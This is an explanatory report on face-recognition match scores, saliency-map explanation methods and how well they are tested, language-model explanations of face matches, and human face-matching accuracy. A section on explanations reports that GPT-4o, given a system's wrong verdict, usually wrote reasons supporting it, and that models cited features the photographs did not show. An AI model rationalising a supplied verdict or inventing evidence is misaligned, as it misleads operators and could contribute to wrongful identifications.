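Fitting c(d) to the data sets the constants L, k, d₀ and b. If the system reports a match, the confidence is c(d). If it reports a non-match, the confidence is 1 − c(d). So when 90 percent of the pairs at some distance show the same person, a match at that distance gets a confidence of 0.9. When only 20 percent do, a non-match gets 0.8. The confidence ranges from 0.5, no better than a coin toss, to 1.

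This is easier to read than a cosine similarity and, unlike it, is based on how often the system was right. Knoche and Rigoll say that anyone using it in the field needs to refit the curve on validation data. Those data would have to resemble the real photographs. They would also need a realistic mix of same-person and different-person pairs, which is much harder to get.

The example benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has as many same-person pairs as different-person pairs, so its prior odds are 1 to 1. With those odds, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 corresponds to a confidence of 99.99 percent. For the candidate in the shop case, with prior odds of 1 to 100,000, the same ratio gave a probability of 9 percent. The photographs and the system could be identical in both cases. An operator who saw "99.99 percent" beside a search result would have little reason to suspect that it was calculated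 with prior odds of 1 to 1.

### What the number leaves out

A low match score can result from a poor likeness or a poor photograph, and the score alone doesn't show which. The National Academies committee gives the example of a passport-style photograph and a badly focused picture of the same person. Most systems will give this pair a low score, as they would two sharp photographs of strangers. A low score is therefore weak grounds for ruling somebody out unless both images are good.

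Ruifrok, Vergeer and Rodrigues (2022), in *From facial images of different quality to score based LR*, propose first comparing the case image with low-quality pictures of other people. They call the resulting scores the image's "Confusion Score". If the image scores high against many of these people, a high score against the candidate is only weak evidence that the candidate is the person in the image.

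Lookalikes are another problem, since a search of a large gallery is likely to find them. Geradts tested artificial lookalikes, and 74 to 84 percent of the pairs received a likelihood ratio above 1. Between 7 and 9 percent received a ratio above 100. A detective might assume even prior odds because the candidate is already a suspect, and a ratio of 100 would then make it 99 percent probable that the two lookalikes were one person. Those odds may be too high, since the candidate may be a suspect only because the search picked out the person in the gallery who looked most like the thief.

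The score also doesn't include the evidence behind it. An operator can't tell from 0.93 whether the ears match, or whether they were clear enough in the images for the system to compare. The committee says systems typically don't use marks like the moles that can distinguish identical twins, because the images they work from are so small. Two photographs can therefore get a high score even when a mole clearly visible in one is missing from the other.

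## How do heat maps explain a match, and are they true to the system?

A saliency map, or heat map, colors the regions of a face image that raised or lowered the match score most. Developers usually make these maps after the system has given its result, either by covering parts of the face and measuring how the score changes or by tracing the score back through the network to the pixels. Both methods estimate each region's effect on the score, and the estimates may be wrong.

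### Covering parts of the face

In *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, Mery and Morris compared two photographs of the gymnast Simone Biles and got a similarity score of 0.5699. Covering one eye in the second photograph lowered the score to 0.4226, while covering an ear instead lowered it only to 0.5643, so the eye contributed much more to the score.

The effect of covering one part can depend on what else is visible. CorrRISE, which Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023) introduced in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, therefore covers several random patches at once and does so many times. In the 2024 version, Lu and colleagues follow these steps:

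1. Make 1,000 masks, each with ten black squares, 30 pixels wide, at random places on an image 112 pixels wide.
2. Lay one mask over the first photograph, leave the second alone, and calculate the match score.
3. Repeat this for every mask.
4. For each pixel, calculate the correlation between whether it was visible and how high the score was.
5. Put the pixels with positive correlations in a map of similar regions, and those with negative correlations in a map of dissimilar regions.
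6. Do the same for the second photograph.

They mask only one photograph at a time because a system can mistake two unrelated faces for a match when both are masked.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A traveller in a scarf scores 0.60 against a passport photograph. The traveller's picture has four regions: the eyes, the nose, the scarf and the wall behind. Covering the eyes lowers the score by 0.20, and covering the nose lowers it by 0.12. Covering the scarf raises it by 0.04, because the passport photograph has no scarf. Covering the wall changes nothing. Six masks, each hiding two regions, give these scores:

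| Regions covered | Match score |
|---|---|
| Eyes and nose | 0.28 |
| Eyes and scarf | 0.44 |
| Eyes and wall | 0.40 |
| Nose and scarf | 0.52 |
| Nose and wall | 0.48 |
| Scarf and wall | 0.64 |

Now write v for a region's visibility (1 if visible, 0 if covered) and s for the score. The correlation is:

Σ(v − average v)(s − average s) ÷ √(Σ(v − average v)² × Σ(s − average s)²)

For the eyes, this is 0.26 ÷ √(1.5 × 0.0728), or 0.79. The other regions work the same way:

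| Region | Average score when visible | Average score when covered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Nose | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Scarf | 0.39 | 0.53 | −0.67 |
| Wall | 0.41 | 0.51 | −0.42 |

The map would correctly mark the eyes and nose as similar and the scarf as dissimilar. But it would also mark the wall as dissimilar, although the wall has no effect on the score. This happens because every mask covers two regions, so a mask that covers the wall covers only one other region, and the score tends to be higher.

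CorrRISE uses more squares, and they can overlap, so the effect should be weaker than in this example, but it would still be in the same direction because every mask has ten squares. This may help explain why CorrRISE's maps of dissimilar regions often marked the background when Zhang and Günther (2026) ran it on three collections of face photographs in *FAME*. They say these marks are incorrect because the background doesn't influence the embedding. An operator shouldn't conclude that the system relied on a wall because the map colors it.

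Mery and Morris avoid random masks. One of their methods moves a soft-edged circle across the face in regular steps and records how far the score falls at each position. Another covers the most important spot, then the next most important, and continues until the score hardly changes. They also work in reverse, starting from a black image and adding back whichever piece of the face raises the score most. Their preferred map averages four such methods and gives the same result each time, whereas maps from random masks vary slightly from run to run. They draw the result as contour lines instead of solid color so that a person can see the face underneath.

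### Tracing the score back through the network

The other approach uses gradients. A pixel's gradient is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A network is a long chain of arithmetic, so software can work backwards from the score and calculate the gradients of all the pixels in one pass. Developers also use this technique, called backpropagation, to train networks.

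*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) presents xSSAB, a method that traces a match score back to the pixels. When both embeddings are scaled to length 1, the score is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. xSSAB divides the match threshold by the number of products, then counts products above that value as arguments for a match and products below it as arguments against. It traces each group back to the pixels to make a separate map, subtracts one map from the other and blurs the result.

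When the three-number embeddings from the first section, (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), are scaled to length 1, their products are 0.44, 0.22 and 0.22, which add up to the score of 0.89. With a threshold of 0.85, each product's equal share is 0.28. The first product is above that share, so it is an argument for a match. The other two are below it, so they are arguments against, even though the pair matches. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.60, the share falls to 0.20 and all three become arguments for a match. The map can therefore change with the threshold, even when the faces and the score stay the same.

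The map also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating both arrows, as in the first section, leaves the score at 0.89 but changes the products to −0.02, 0.68 and 0.22. With the threshold at 0.85, the second product is now the only argument for a match. Training doesn't favor one rotation over another, so two networks that gave every pair of faces the same score could still produce different maps. The arithmetic doesn't show how large the difference would be in practice.

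Gradients can also be noisy, since they may jump sharply between neighboring pixels or shrink to almost nothing as they pass back through the network. To reduce this problem, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (FGGB), trace each number in the embedding back to the pixels separately. They rescale the resulting maps so that none fades away, then add them, weighting each by how far its product lies above or below the equal share. FGGB therefore still uses the equal share, and its maps still depend on the axes.

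Tracing and covering differ most in speed and access. On one machine, Huber and colleagues' tracing method took 0.24 seconds per map, while Knoche and Rigoll's covering method, xFace, took about 12.5 seconds because it runs the network 2,260 times per map. A forensic examiner can wait that long, but a border officer with a queue probably can't. However, covering requires only the ability to submit altered photographs and read the scores, whereas tracing requires access to the network itself, which sellers of commercial systems may not provide.

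Grad-CAM, an older family of gradient methods, makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers instead of tracing gradients back to the pixels. It then stretches this map, often seven by seven cells, over the photograph. Stretching the map assumes that each cell reflects only the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested that assumption on face networks of different depths. It roughly held for the shallowest, but in deeper networks, cells at the top of the grid drew on the center of the face. A stretched map from a deeper network can therefore mark the forehead when the evidence came from the nose.

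Their own method, FAME, adjusts the pixels to lower the score, changing each by at most one brightness level out of 255 per step. After 500 steps, it marks the places where the photograph has changed most. It needs access to the network but not xSSAB's equal share, and its developers say it is relatively slow.

### Named features, fine detail and "what if" explanations

A patch of color on a cheek can be hard to interpret. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, divide the image into 13 areas, such as the eyes and nose, with one for the background. They remove the same area from both photographs, record how the score changes, and adjust for the area's size so that a cheek doesn't outrank an eye just by being bigger. The operator gets a chart of named areas as well as a map. *Found in Translation* (2025)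 similarly pairs its maps with a table showing how much each area contributed. (Other researchers have models put the explanation into words.)

Named areas are easier to discuss, but somebody has to choose them, and Doh and colleagues warn that human concepts can bias the explanation. For example, their own list leaves out ears and hair, partly because their software doesn't outline them and partly because earlier work suggested that ears matter little. The chart would therefore have no entry for the shop thief's notched ear, the best visible evidence in that case. The network may not have used the notch anyway. Williford and colleagues looked at maps from two networks, which centered on the eyes, nose, brow and mouth, and found no sign that the matchers relied on scars, marks or blemishes.

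Some of the information a network uses may have no location in the photograph. In *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, Huber and Damer (2024) split each photograph into frequency bands, from broad patterns of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). They removed one band at a time from both photographs and charted the change in the score. In their examples, the low and middle bands, roughly 1 to 28, mattered most, and bands 40 to 56 much less. When they reduced the photographs to a quarter of their resolution and enlarged them again, the system depended even more on the low bands.

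Huber and Damer wanted to include in their explanations patterns that networks can detect but people can't see. They cite an argument that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on such patterns. In their charts, the finest detail mattered least, which is mildly reassuring for face recognition. But a bar chart of frequency bands doesn't show an officer what to check in the photograph, so it is probably more useful to a developer.

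A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. If the threshold for the traveller in the scarf is 0.62, the score of 0.60 is a non-match, but covering the scarf raises it to 0.64, which is a match. An officer told that "the system would have reported a match without the scarf" can ask the traveller to take it off. FAME's altered photographs are also counterfactuals, but they use a technique first developed to fool face-recognition systems with small changes to the pixels. Such a change might turn a match into a non-match without giving an officer anything to look for.

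### Tests with a known answer

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with how the system works. Most face maps mark the eyes and nose, so a program that always colored the middle of the face would look about right. Lu and colleagues tested whether maps depended on the network by replacing its trained values with random ones. CorrRISE's maps became meaningless, as they should, because the randomized network no longer recognized faces. A map can pass this test and still be inaccurate.

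To measure a heat map's accuracy, researchers need to know which part of the face it should mark, so they build test cases in which they control the answer. Williford and colleagues call their version the inpainting game. They took 561 photographs of 95 people and erased one part of the face at a time, such as the nose or eyebrows. Software filled the gap with a plausible substitute, producing an artificial lookalike who differed from the real person only there. They combined these images into 3,648 sets, each containing a probe image, another photograph of the same person, and a lookalike. An accurate map of why the probe matched the person instead of the lookalike should mark the altered part.

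The researchers replaced the marked pixels in the probe with pixels from an altered version of the same photograph, then checked whether the network now rated the lookalike as the closer match. They didn't just count the marked pixels inside the altered part, because some of those pixels may not affect identity. They also counted how many unaltered pixels the map had wrongly marked.

Williford and colleagues' best method, DISE, covers small spots, mostly around the eyes and nose. On the deepest of the three networks, it flipped the identity in 44 percent of cases when it could wrongly mark only 1 percent of the unaltered pixels, and in 82 percent when allowed 5 percent. Subtree EBP, which traces activity through the network's internal units, flipped the identity in 27 percent of cases at the 1 percent limit. For eyebrows alone, DISE succeeded in 72 percent of cases and subtree EBP in 7 percent.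 The researchers think subtree EBP failed there because the network doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes.

The game, though, can use only the sets in which the network can distinguish the real person from the lookalike, which for this network was 543 of the 3,648. In most of the others, changing one feature didn't change the identity enough. The game therefore tests maps on cases where a single region can change the decision. A map that does well on these might do worse on ordinary matches, where the evidence is spread across the face.

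Huber and colleagues built a different test, Patch-LFW, from 6,000 pairs in the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection. They pasted 27 small squares into one photograph of each pair. The squares came from the other person in the pair, or from somebody else if both photographs showed the same person. One network, ArcFace, had an error rate of 0.5 percent before the squares were added. Afterward, it falsely matched 66 percent of the different-person pairs and missed 61 percent of the same-person pairs.

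The test then restores the original pixels in the order the map ranks them, 5 percent at a time, and measures how quickly the errors disappear. The table gives the area under the error curve for ArcFace, and a lower value is better. The xFace figures are ranges because the method has three versions.

| How the pixels were ranked | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| xFace (covering) | 4.6 to 6.9 | 5.3 to 7.8 |
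| xSSAB (tracing) | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| At random | 13.0 | 17.0 |

Both methods beat random choice, and the slower one was clearly better than xSSAB. The result is more convincing because Huber and colleagues, who ran the test, developed xSSAB themselves.

### Deleting and restoring what the map marks

Altered faces take work to make, so most researchers use simpler tests that run on ordinary photographs. The deletion test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few percent at a time, and plots how accurately the system still recognizes faces. If the map is right, accuracy should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under the curve, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

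Lu and colleagues ran the deletion test on Labeled Faces in the Wild. They scored maps of similar regions in matching pairs separately from maps of dissimilar regions in non-matching pairs. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Method | Similar regions | Dissimilar regions |
|---|---|---|
| CorrRISE (covering) | 23.4 | 79.6 |
| xFace (covering) | 25.5 | 75.6 |
| FGGB (tracing) | 25.7 | 45.0 |
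| xSSAB (tracing) | 27.0 | 48.1 |

Covering did slightly better at explaining matches, and tracing did much better at explaining non-matches. Lu and colleagues think covering struggles with non-matches because two strangers already have a low score, so hiding part of a face barely changes it. As a partial remedy, they also fill the hidden squares with pixels from the other person's photograph. If the score jumps, the two people must have differed there. This improved CorrRISE's figure for dissimilar regions from 79.6 to 63.7. For now, an operator has more reason to trust a covering map when it explains a match than when it explains a non-match.

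These figures need a baseline, because removing any part of a face can hurt recognition. In *Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization* (2025), deleting the most strongly marked 20 percent of the map reduced the system's confidence by 62 percent on average, compared with 42 percent for a random map. The map was better than chance, but most of the drop would have happened without it.

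*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) also included random maps, but tracked the match score instead of accuracy. xSSAB scored about the same as the random maps in the insertion test (0.660 against 0.658), but did much better in the deletion test, where lower is better (0.481 against 0.658). The same maps can therefore look useless in one test and informative in the other. xFace clearly beat the random maps in both tests, although its scores for some individual pairs fell to about the level of chance. An operator sees one map of one pair, so a good average gives only limited assurance about that map.

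A map's score also depends on how researchers run the test. Tracing tends to produce scattered dots, which score badly when a system has to recognize a face from a few isolated pixels. In their paper on FGGB, Lu and colleagues blur every map before testing it, which they consider fairer. But the operator may not see the blurred version that was scored.

Zhang and Günther's 2026 retest included surveillance-camera photographs. With their deepest network and the farthest camera, the five methods they compared scored between 51 and 55 percent for deletion and between 54 and 60 percent for insertion. A system that rejects every pair gets 50 percent in this test, so there was little recognition for the heat maps to explain, and the methods' scores barely differed. The test is therefore least informative about the kind of picture a detective is likely to have. With the nearest camera, insertion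 scores ranged from 75 to 88 percent.

FAME scored best on most measures in that retest, as CorrRISE did for similar regions when its own developers tested it. Some margins were tiny. For matching frontal photographs with profiles, FAME's insertion score was 96.2 and CorrRISE's was 96.1. Zhang and Günther say that no metric for evaluating visual explanations is generally accepted.

### Why a good score may not be enough

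A face with black squares on it is unlike most of the photographs a network learned from. The score may fall because the squares hide evidence the system used, or just because the picture is unusual. Zhang and Günther point out that the squares add sharp edges, which a network may treat as features. *Found in Translation* adds that altering one patch may change how the network processes the whole face. The deletion test has the same weakness. It may also favor covering methods, because it tests their maps with the same kind of damage they used to make them.

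One reply is to hide regions in other ways. Lu and colleagues replaced the black squares with random or smoothly fading values, and CorrRISE's deletion score changed only from 23.4 to 24.0 and 24.6. Williford and colleagues got better results from blurring than from gray patches, though Zhang and Günther object that modern networks can often recognize a blurred face. Patch-LFW provides stronger evidence because it restores real pixels and uses no black squares. The covering method still did best there, so its advantage can't come entirely from a test that suits it, but any particular map may still have the problem.

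The methods also disagree with each other. Lu and colleagues show a search result in which CorrRISE and xFace marked the nose and beard of the top candidate, FGGB marked the nose, and xSSAB marked the eyebrows. They admit that it is hard to tell from the pictures which map is most accurate. An operator who received only the xSSAB map might compare the eyebrows and never look at the beard.

The maps could differ without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Covering a region shows how the score changes when the whole region disappears, while a gradient shows how it changes when a pixel changes slightly. If a network can recognize someone from either eye alone, covering one eye would barely change the score, even though the network uses both. A map should therefore come with a description of what it measures that is more specific than "the regions the system used."

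The most serious limitation for an operator is that a map shows where the evidence was, but not what it was or how much it should count. A red nose could mean that the shape matched, or the shading, or something that people can't see. Maps also don't help much with lookalikes, as the shop search suggested. In two examples from Lu and colleagues, the system matched a probe image with both the right person and a lookalike. The maps of the false matches marked the nose and mouth, though more weakly than the maps of the true matches did. They showed no strong dissimilar region, so someone who saw only the false match would have little reason to doubt it.

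Lu and colleagues also show photos of two different people that ArcFace wrongly matched and another network, AdaFace, correctly rejected. ArcFace's map highlights strong regions of similarity, while AdaFace's highlights strong regions of dissimilarity. The researchers reasonably present this as evidence that the maps are meaningful, but the maps mostly repeat what the two decisions already showed and don't show which network was right.

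Maps are more useful for catching mistakes such as a model relying on snow to tell wolves from huskies. Mery and Morris compared four deep networks with an older matcher that used hand-designed measurements. The older matcher's maps often centered on whatever was blocking the face, such as a hand or a mask, while the deep networks mostly ignored it. A buyer can learn something about the older matcher from this, but it would take experiments with people to find out whether maps improve operators' decisions.

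### Building the map into the score

Like Rudin, Ozturk and colleagues prefer matchers that need no separate explanation. Their system, RRFNet, cuts a face image into 33 overlapping squares, each 28 pixels wide, and computes an embedding for each square without looking at the rest of the face. The average of these embeddings represents the face. When the system compares two faces, the match score is:

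score = Σ (embedding of square i in the first face · embedding of square j in the second) ÷ (length of the first sum × length of the second sum)

The dot is the multiply-and-add step used in cosine similarity, and "sum" means the total of a face's 33 embeddings. The score is therefore the total of 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons between squares. Each comparison's contribution is part of the system's own calculation, so nobody has to guess it.

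The design lost little or no accuracy. Across seven standard tests, the best version with 28-pixel squares averaged 95.20 percent, compared with 95.09 for ArcFace trained on the same photographs. A version with larger squares reached 95.69. The tests compare pairs of photographs rather than searching a gallery of millions, so they don't show whether the design can perform as well as the best commercial systems. They give some support to Rudin's view that a model can be understandable without being less accurate.

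An operator can't read the map as "nose matched nose, mouth matched mouth", because a square's closest counterpart is often elsewhere on the other face. In matching pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, it was in the same position only 46 percent of the time. When one photograph was frontal and the other a profile, the figure was 20 percent. Each square's contribution is exact, but an ordinary opaque network produces the square's embedding. The operator would therefore learn how much the square over the nose added to the score, but not what the network detected there.

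## Can a system explain a match in words?

A heat map can highlight the nose, but a sentence could tell an operator what about the nose mattered, such as a bump on the bridge to look for in both photographs. Researchers have tried three ways to produce such sentences. One gives a language model the region scores from a conventional system and asks it to summarize them. Another trains a single model to compare two faces and explain the result. The third and simplest shows two photographs to a general-purpose vision-language model and asks whether they are the same person.

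### Turning region scores into sentences

In *Found in Translation*, three small language models received the table of contributions from ten facial areas, but not the photographs. In the published example, the right eye contributed −0.0039 (dissimilar) and the right side of the nose contributed 0.0010 (similar).

All three models contradicted the table. CodeLlama listed the eyes among the differences, then called the same areas similarities in the next sentence. Beagle named five areas and put three of them in the wrong category. With a less detailed prompt, CodeLlama cited the distance between the eyes, which it had no way to measure. The researchers also asked 61 people which model's text they preferred, but not whether they had noticed the mistakes. Beagle's text was the most popular.

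Newer models would probably copy ten numbers correctly, and a fixed template certainly would, but the sentences still could be no more faithful than the region scores. The advantage of this design is that an operator who has the table can check the text against it.

### A model trained to explain itself

In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) built a model that turns two photographs into embeddings and passes them to GPT-2, an older language model, which writes the explanation. Training it required tens of thousands of written explanations, so they had another model, Llama 3.2, produce them. Llama first described each face separately. They then paired the faces, told Llama whether each pair matched, and had it combine the two descriptions into a paragraph explaining why. They report that human annotators later verified the explanations, but don't say how.

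Llama had the answer before it wrote each training example, so the examples show how to justify a known answer and don't record what led a system to a decision.

Hannan and colleagues scored VerLM by how closely its wording and meaning resembled Llama's. On one measure, which runs from 0 to 1, VerLM scored 0.40 and a simpler design scored 0.33. They don't report how often VerLM correctly judged whether two faces matched.

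The VerLM paper's own examples show why resemblance to a reference text is a weak test. Llama described one pair of photographs as a bald man with blue eyes. VerLM's explanation for that pair mentioned dark brown eyes and a slight variation in hair color and style. For another pair, VerLM described both people as having a straight nose, then listed nose shape among the differences. At least five of the 20 example pairs got nearly the same description, with an oval face, almond-shaped dark brown eyes and a straight nose.

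### Asking a general-purpose model

Estrada-Real and colleagues tested four general-purpose models on their 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They asked each model for a similarity score and a short justification, and advised it to look at features such as the eyes and jawline and to ignore clothing and background. The table includes each system's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where its false match and false non-match rates are equal.

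| System | Equal error rate | True matches missed at a false match rate of 0.1% | True matches missed at a false match rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace (dedicated) | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| MagFace (dedicated) | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen | 1.5% | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| Ovis | 3.0% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| Intern | 3.3% | 34.1% | 63.6% |

Every general model beat the dedicated ones by equal error rate. At the strictest threshold, though, the best general model missed more than three times as many true matches as the dedicated ones. Coarse scoring probably contributes to this, since a model that mostly scores in steps of 0.05 can't separate the most similar strangers from true matches. The last column is also less certain than it looks, because 0.01 percent of 100,000 different-person pairs is only ten pairs. But Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) also found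 in a benchmark that such models lag behind specialized ones when high precision matters. Border and police systems often use stricter thresholds than any in the table.

The dedicated systems' figures are odd, though. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested AdaFace on tightly cropped photographs from the same collection, and it missed only about 1 percent of true matches at a false match rate of 0.01 percent. In the newer study it missed about 6 percent at either threshold, which suggests that the threshold doesn't explain the difference. The software may have cropped the wrong face from photographs of several people. The general models received the whole photograph, so part of Gemma's lead may come from the cropping.

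The photographs are also public, and Estrada-Real and colleagues warn that the models' training data may include them. A model that had learned a well-known person's face could get the answer right without making the comparison it describes.

### Do the justifications improve accuracy?

Estrada-Real and colleagues then had two models assess each pair and a third make the final decision. They tried 12 combinations of models, each with four different sets of information for the deciding model, which made 48 versions.

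| What the deciding model received | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Two scores | 1.17% |
| Two scores and their justifications | 1.22% |
| The photographs and two scores | 1.08% |
| The photographs, two scores and their justifications | 1.06% |

All four figures are slightly better than the 1.30 percent Gemma achieved on its own. But at a false match rate of 0.01 percent, none of the 48 versions missed fewer true matches than Gemma did alone.

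Adding the justifications hardly changed the best results, but it helped the weaker deciders, Intern and Ovis, when they also had the photographs. For example, adding the photographs raised Intern's best equal error rate from 1.17 to 1.71 percent, and adding the justifications then lowered it to 1.34 percent.

The researchers conclude that the scores already contained most of what the deciding model used. This is reasonable, because a justification may only restate its score in words. The justifications could still help people, who may want to know what to look at even if the decision stays the same. The finding also doesn't show whether the justifications are true. Accuracy could stay level because the text was correct but redundant, or because it was wrong and the deciding model gave it little weight.

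The justifications did have some influence. With only the two scores, the deciding model gave a score close to their average. When it also had the justifications and the two scores were far apart, such as 0.95 and 0.00, it usually gave a score near the lower one. This is cautious, but the lower score may be wrong.

### What the confident errors looked like

Estrada-Real and colleagues also read some of the explanations themselves. For each model, they picked the most confident false match, the most confident false non-match and a correct decision close to the threshold.

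In one false match, Gemma gave two different people a score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. The researchers judged this explanation specific and well grounded in the photographs. The two people did look alike, so an operator who checked each feature would have found the description accurate and might have accepted the false match.

The text was more helpful when a model had compared the wrong people. Intern and Ovis failed to match two photographs of the same man and described differences in gender. One photograph contained a second face, which may have caused the error. An operator who read "one male, one female" about two pictures of the same man would know that something had gone wrong, whereas a score of 0.0 wouldn't have shown what the problem was.

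In another crowded pair, Gemma was the deciding model. It wrote that the other two models had compared the wrong people and called their decisions "fundamentally flawed", yet it lowered its own high score to reflect theirs. The explanation contained the information needed to correct the mistake, but the score only partly reflected it.

Like heat maps, these explanations can reveal that a system used the wrong part of a picture, but they help much less with lookalikes. The researchers inspected only a few hand-picked cases, which isn't enough to tell how often either happens.

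### Features that the photographs don't show

Surveillance images are harder to describe. In *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 10,000 image pairs from a surveillance collection in which many faces are turned far to the side. In some runs, the models also received match scores from conventional face-recognition systems, with or without the match decisions.

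This extra information made the models more accurate. Given only scores, GPT-4o correctly identified 69 percent of the same-person pairs and 77 percent of the different-person pairs. Given the decisions as well, it got 75 and 99 percent. A commercial face-recognition system alone got 99.7 and 100 percent, so a conventional system could already supply the result more accurately than the language model.

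The explanations didn't improve in the same way. They often cited features that a reader couldn't verify or that the model had invented, even when the decision was right. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a profile photograph with a frontal one and cited similar foreheads, noses, ears and eyebrows. It then added that the profile view affected how visible the nose and lips were.

Sony and colleagues don't say what share of the explanations contained invented features. Their numerical measure compares each explanation with others that GPT-4o wrote when it had the right answer. A high value means the text reads like an explanation of a true match, and an explanation can score high even if it includes an invented feature, such as an eyebrow. They call the measure a proxy and acknowledge that it doesn't check the words against the photographs.

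Both models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, and newer models may invent fewer details. But no model can describe someone's left ear from a photograph that doesn't show it.

### Explanations that fit the decision

The 2025 study provides the clearest evidence that a model may write its explanation to suit a decision. Sony and colleagues picked 200 pairs of photographs, including 50 that AdaFace had falsely matched and 50 that it had falsely rejected. They showed each pair to GPT-4o with three prompts.

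| What the prompt contained | False matches GPT-4o got right | False non-matches GPT-4o got right |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace's score and verdict, with a request to explain the verdict | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| A score from an unnamed face-recognition model, with a request to explain it | 12 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Only the question of whether the faces were the same person | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-4o could tell all these faces apart, but when the prompt included AdaFace's wrong verdict, its answers usually supported that verdict. For one false match, it cited eye spacing and nose shape as evidence that the two photographs showed the same person. With the neutral prompt and the same photographs, it cited eye spacing and nose width as evidence that they showed different people. For many of the false matches, it described features that didn't match, but its answer still supported AdaFace's verdict.

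The perfect scores in the last row don't mean GPT-4o is the better matcher, because some of AdaFace's mistakes came from bad crops and were easy to spot. On 2,000 harder pairs of different people that AdaFace had wrongly matched, GPT-4o got 68 percent right. The first prompt also asked it outright to explain why the faces matched, and a person given that instruction might have done the same. But an "explain this match" button beside a search result would send nearly the same instruction.

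GPT-4o also had no access to AdaFace's embeddings or calculations, so its statement that AdaFace had matched two faces by their eye spacing was a guess. An operator might learn something about the faces from such text, but not why AdaFace scored them as it did.

When one language model supplies both the score and the explanation, it writes them piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on the input and what the model has already written. In the sample outputs from Estrada-Real and colleagues and from the 2026 surveillance study, the score or verdict comes first, so the explanation can't have influenced it. Asking for the reasons first would let them affect the verdict, but wouldn't guarantee that they did.

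Detailed language doesn't make an explanation more reliable either. In the 2025 study, Grok-4 correctly told two people apart, and its explanation included a difference of about 20 percent in their crow's feet and a ratio for the shape of each nose. But OSAC advises even human examiners against relying on facial measurements.

### What could researchers score an explanation against?

Researchers can count a system's wrong decisions because two photographs either show the same person or don't. Explanations have no such answer key. Two good ones might mention different features, and a fluent one might resemble the reference text while describing something that isn't in the photographs. Estrada-Real and colleagues gave this as their reason for reading explanations themselves instead of scoring them automatically. Research on recognizing emotions from faces has a similar problem, and *Faithful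 Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) criticizes earlier systems in that field for grading explanations on plausibility or similar wording instead of on whether they reflect what drove the prediction.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks that need no reference text. Both were developed for questions about ordinary photographs but could apply to faces. One breaks an explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the man have a notch in his left ear?", and has another model answer them from the image. The other measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. "Both have almond-shaped eyes and a straight nose" might pass the first check but should do badly on the second, because it fits many pairs of strangers. In the paper's tests, a score combining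 the two checks averaged only 0.16 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even an explanation that passed both checks might not give the real reason for the match. Researchers could test this the way they test heat maps, by altering the feature named in the explanation and seeing whether the score changes. An operator usually can't run that test, but can look for the feature in both photographs and disregard it if it isn't visible in both.

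## How well do people check a system's matches?

The operator still has to compare two faces, whatever the system displays beside a match. People recognize their friends easily, even in poor photographs, but find strangers much harder to recognize. In the usual test, people judge whether two photographs of strangers show the same person. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) puts the average error rate at 10 to 30 percent, depending on the test.

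### Who is good at comparing faces?

People who compare faces for a living aren't necessarily better at it than other people. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and in a second test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of experience or training. Papesh reached a similar conclusion in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, after testing more than 800 notaries, who routinely check identity documents.

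People are also poor judges of their own ability. Carragher and colleagues asked 160 people how confident they were at matching faces, and the answers were almost unrelated to how well they did, so an employer who wants good face matchers has to test for them.

Some groups do better. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), forensic examiners, super-recognizers and "reviewers" all beat students and fingerprint examiners on a difficult test, though individual scores varied widely. Reviewers make quicker decisions, for example on visa applications, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an account by members of the research team.

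*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that super-recognizers decide quickly, with high confidence, and lean toward answering "same person", while examiners decide slowly and lean neither way. The super-recognizers' lean could matter when an operator is checking lookalikes that a search has picked out.

### Why people miss rare mismatches

In most laboratory tests, half of the pairs are mismatches, whereas impostors at a border are rare. Papesh and Goldinger compared frequent and rare mismatches in 2014, and *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) gives their figures. People missed 25 percent of mismatches when mismatches made up half of the pairs, and nearly 50 percent when they made up only 10 percent of the pairs.

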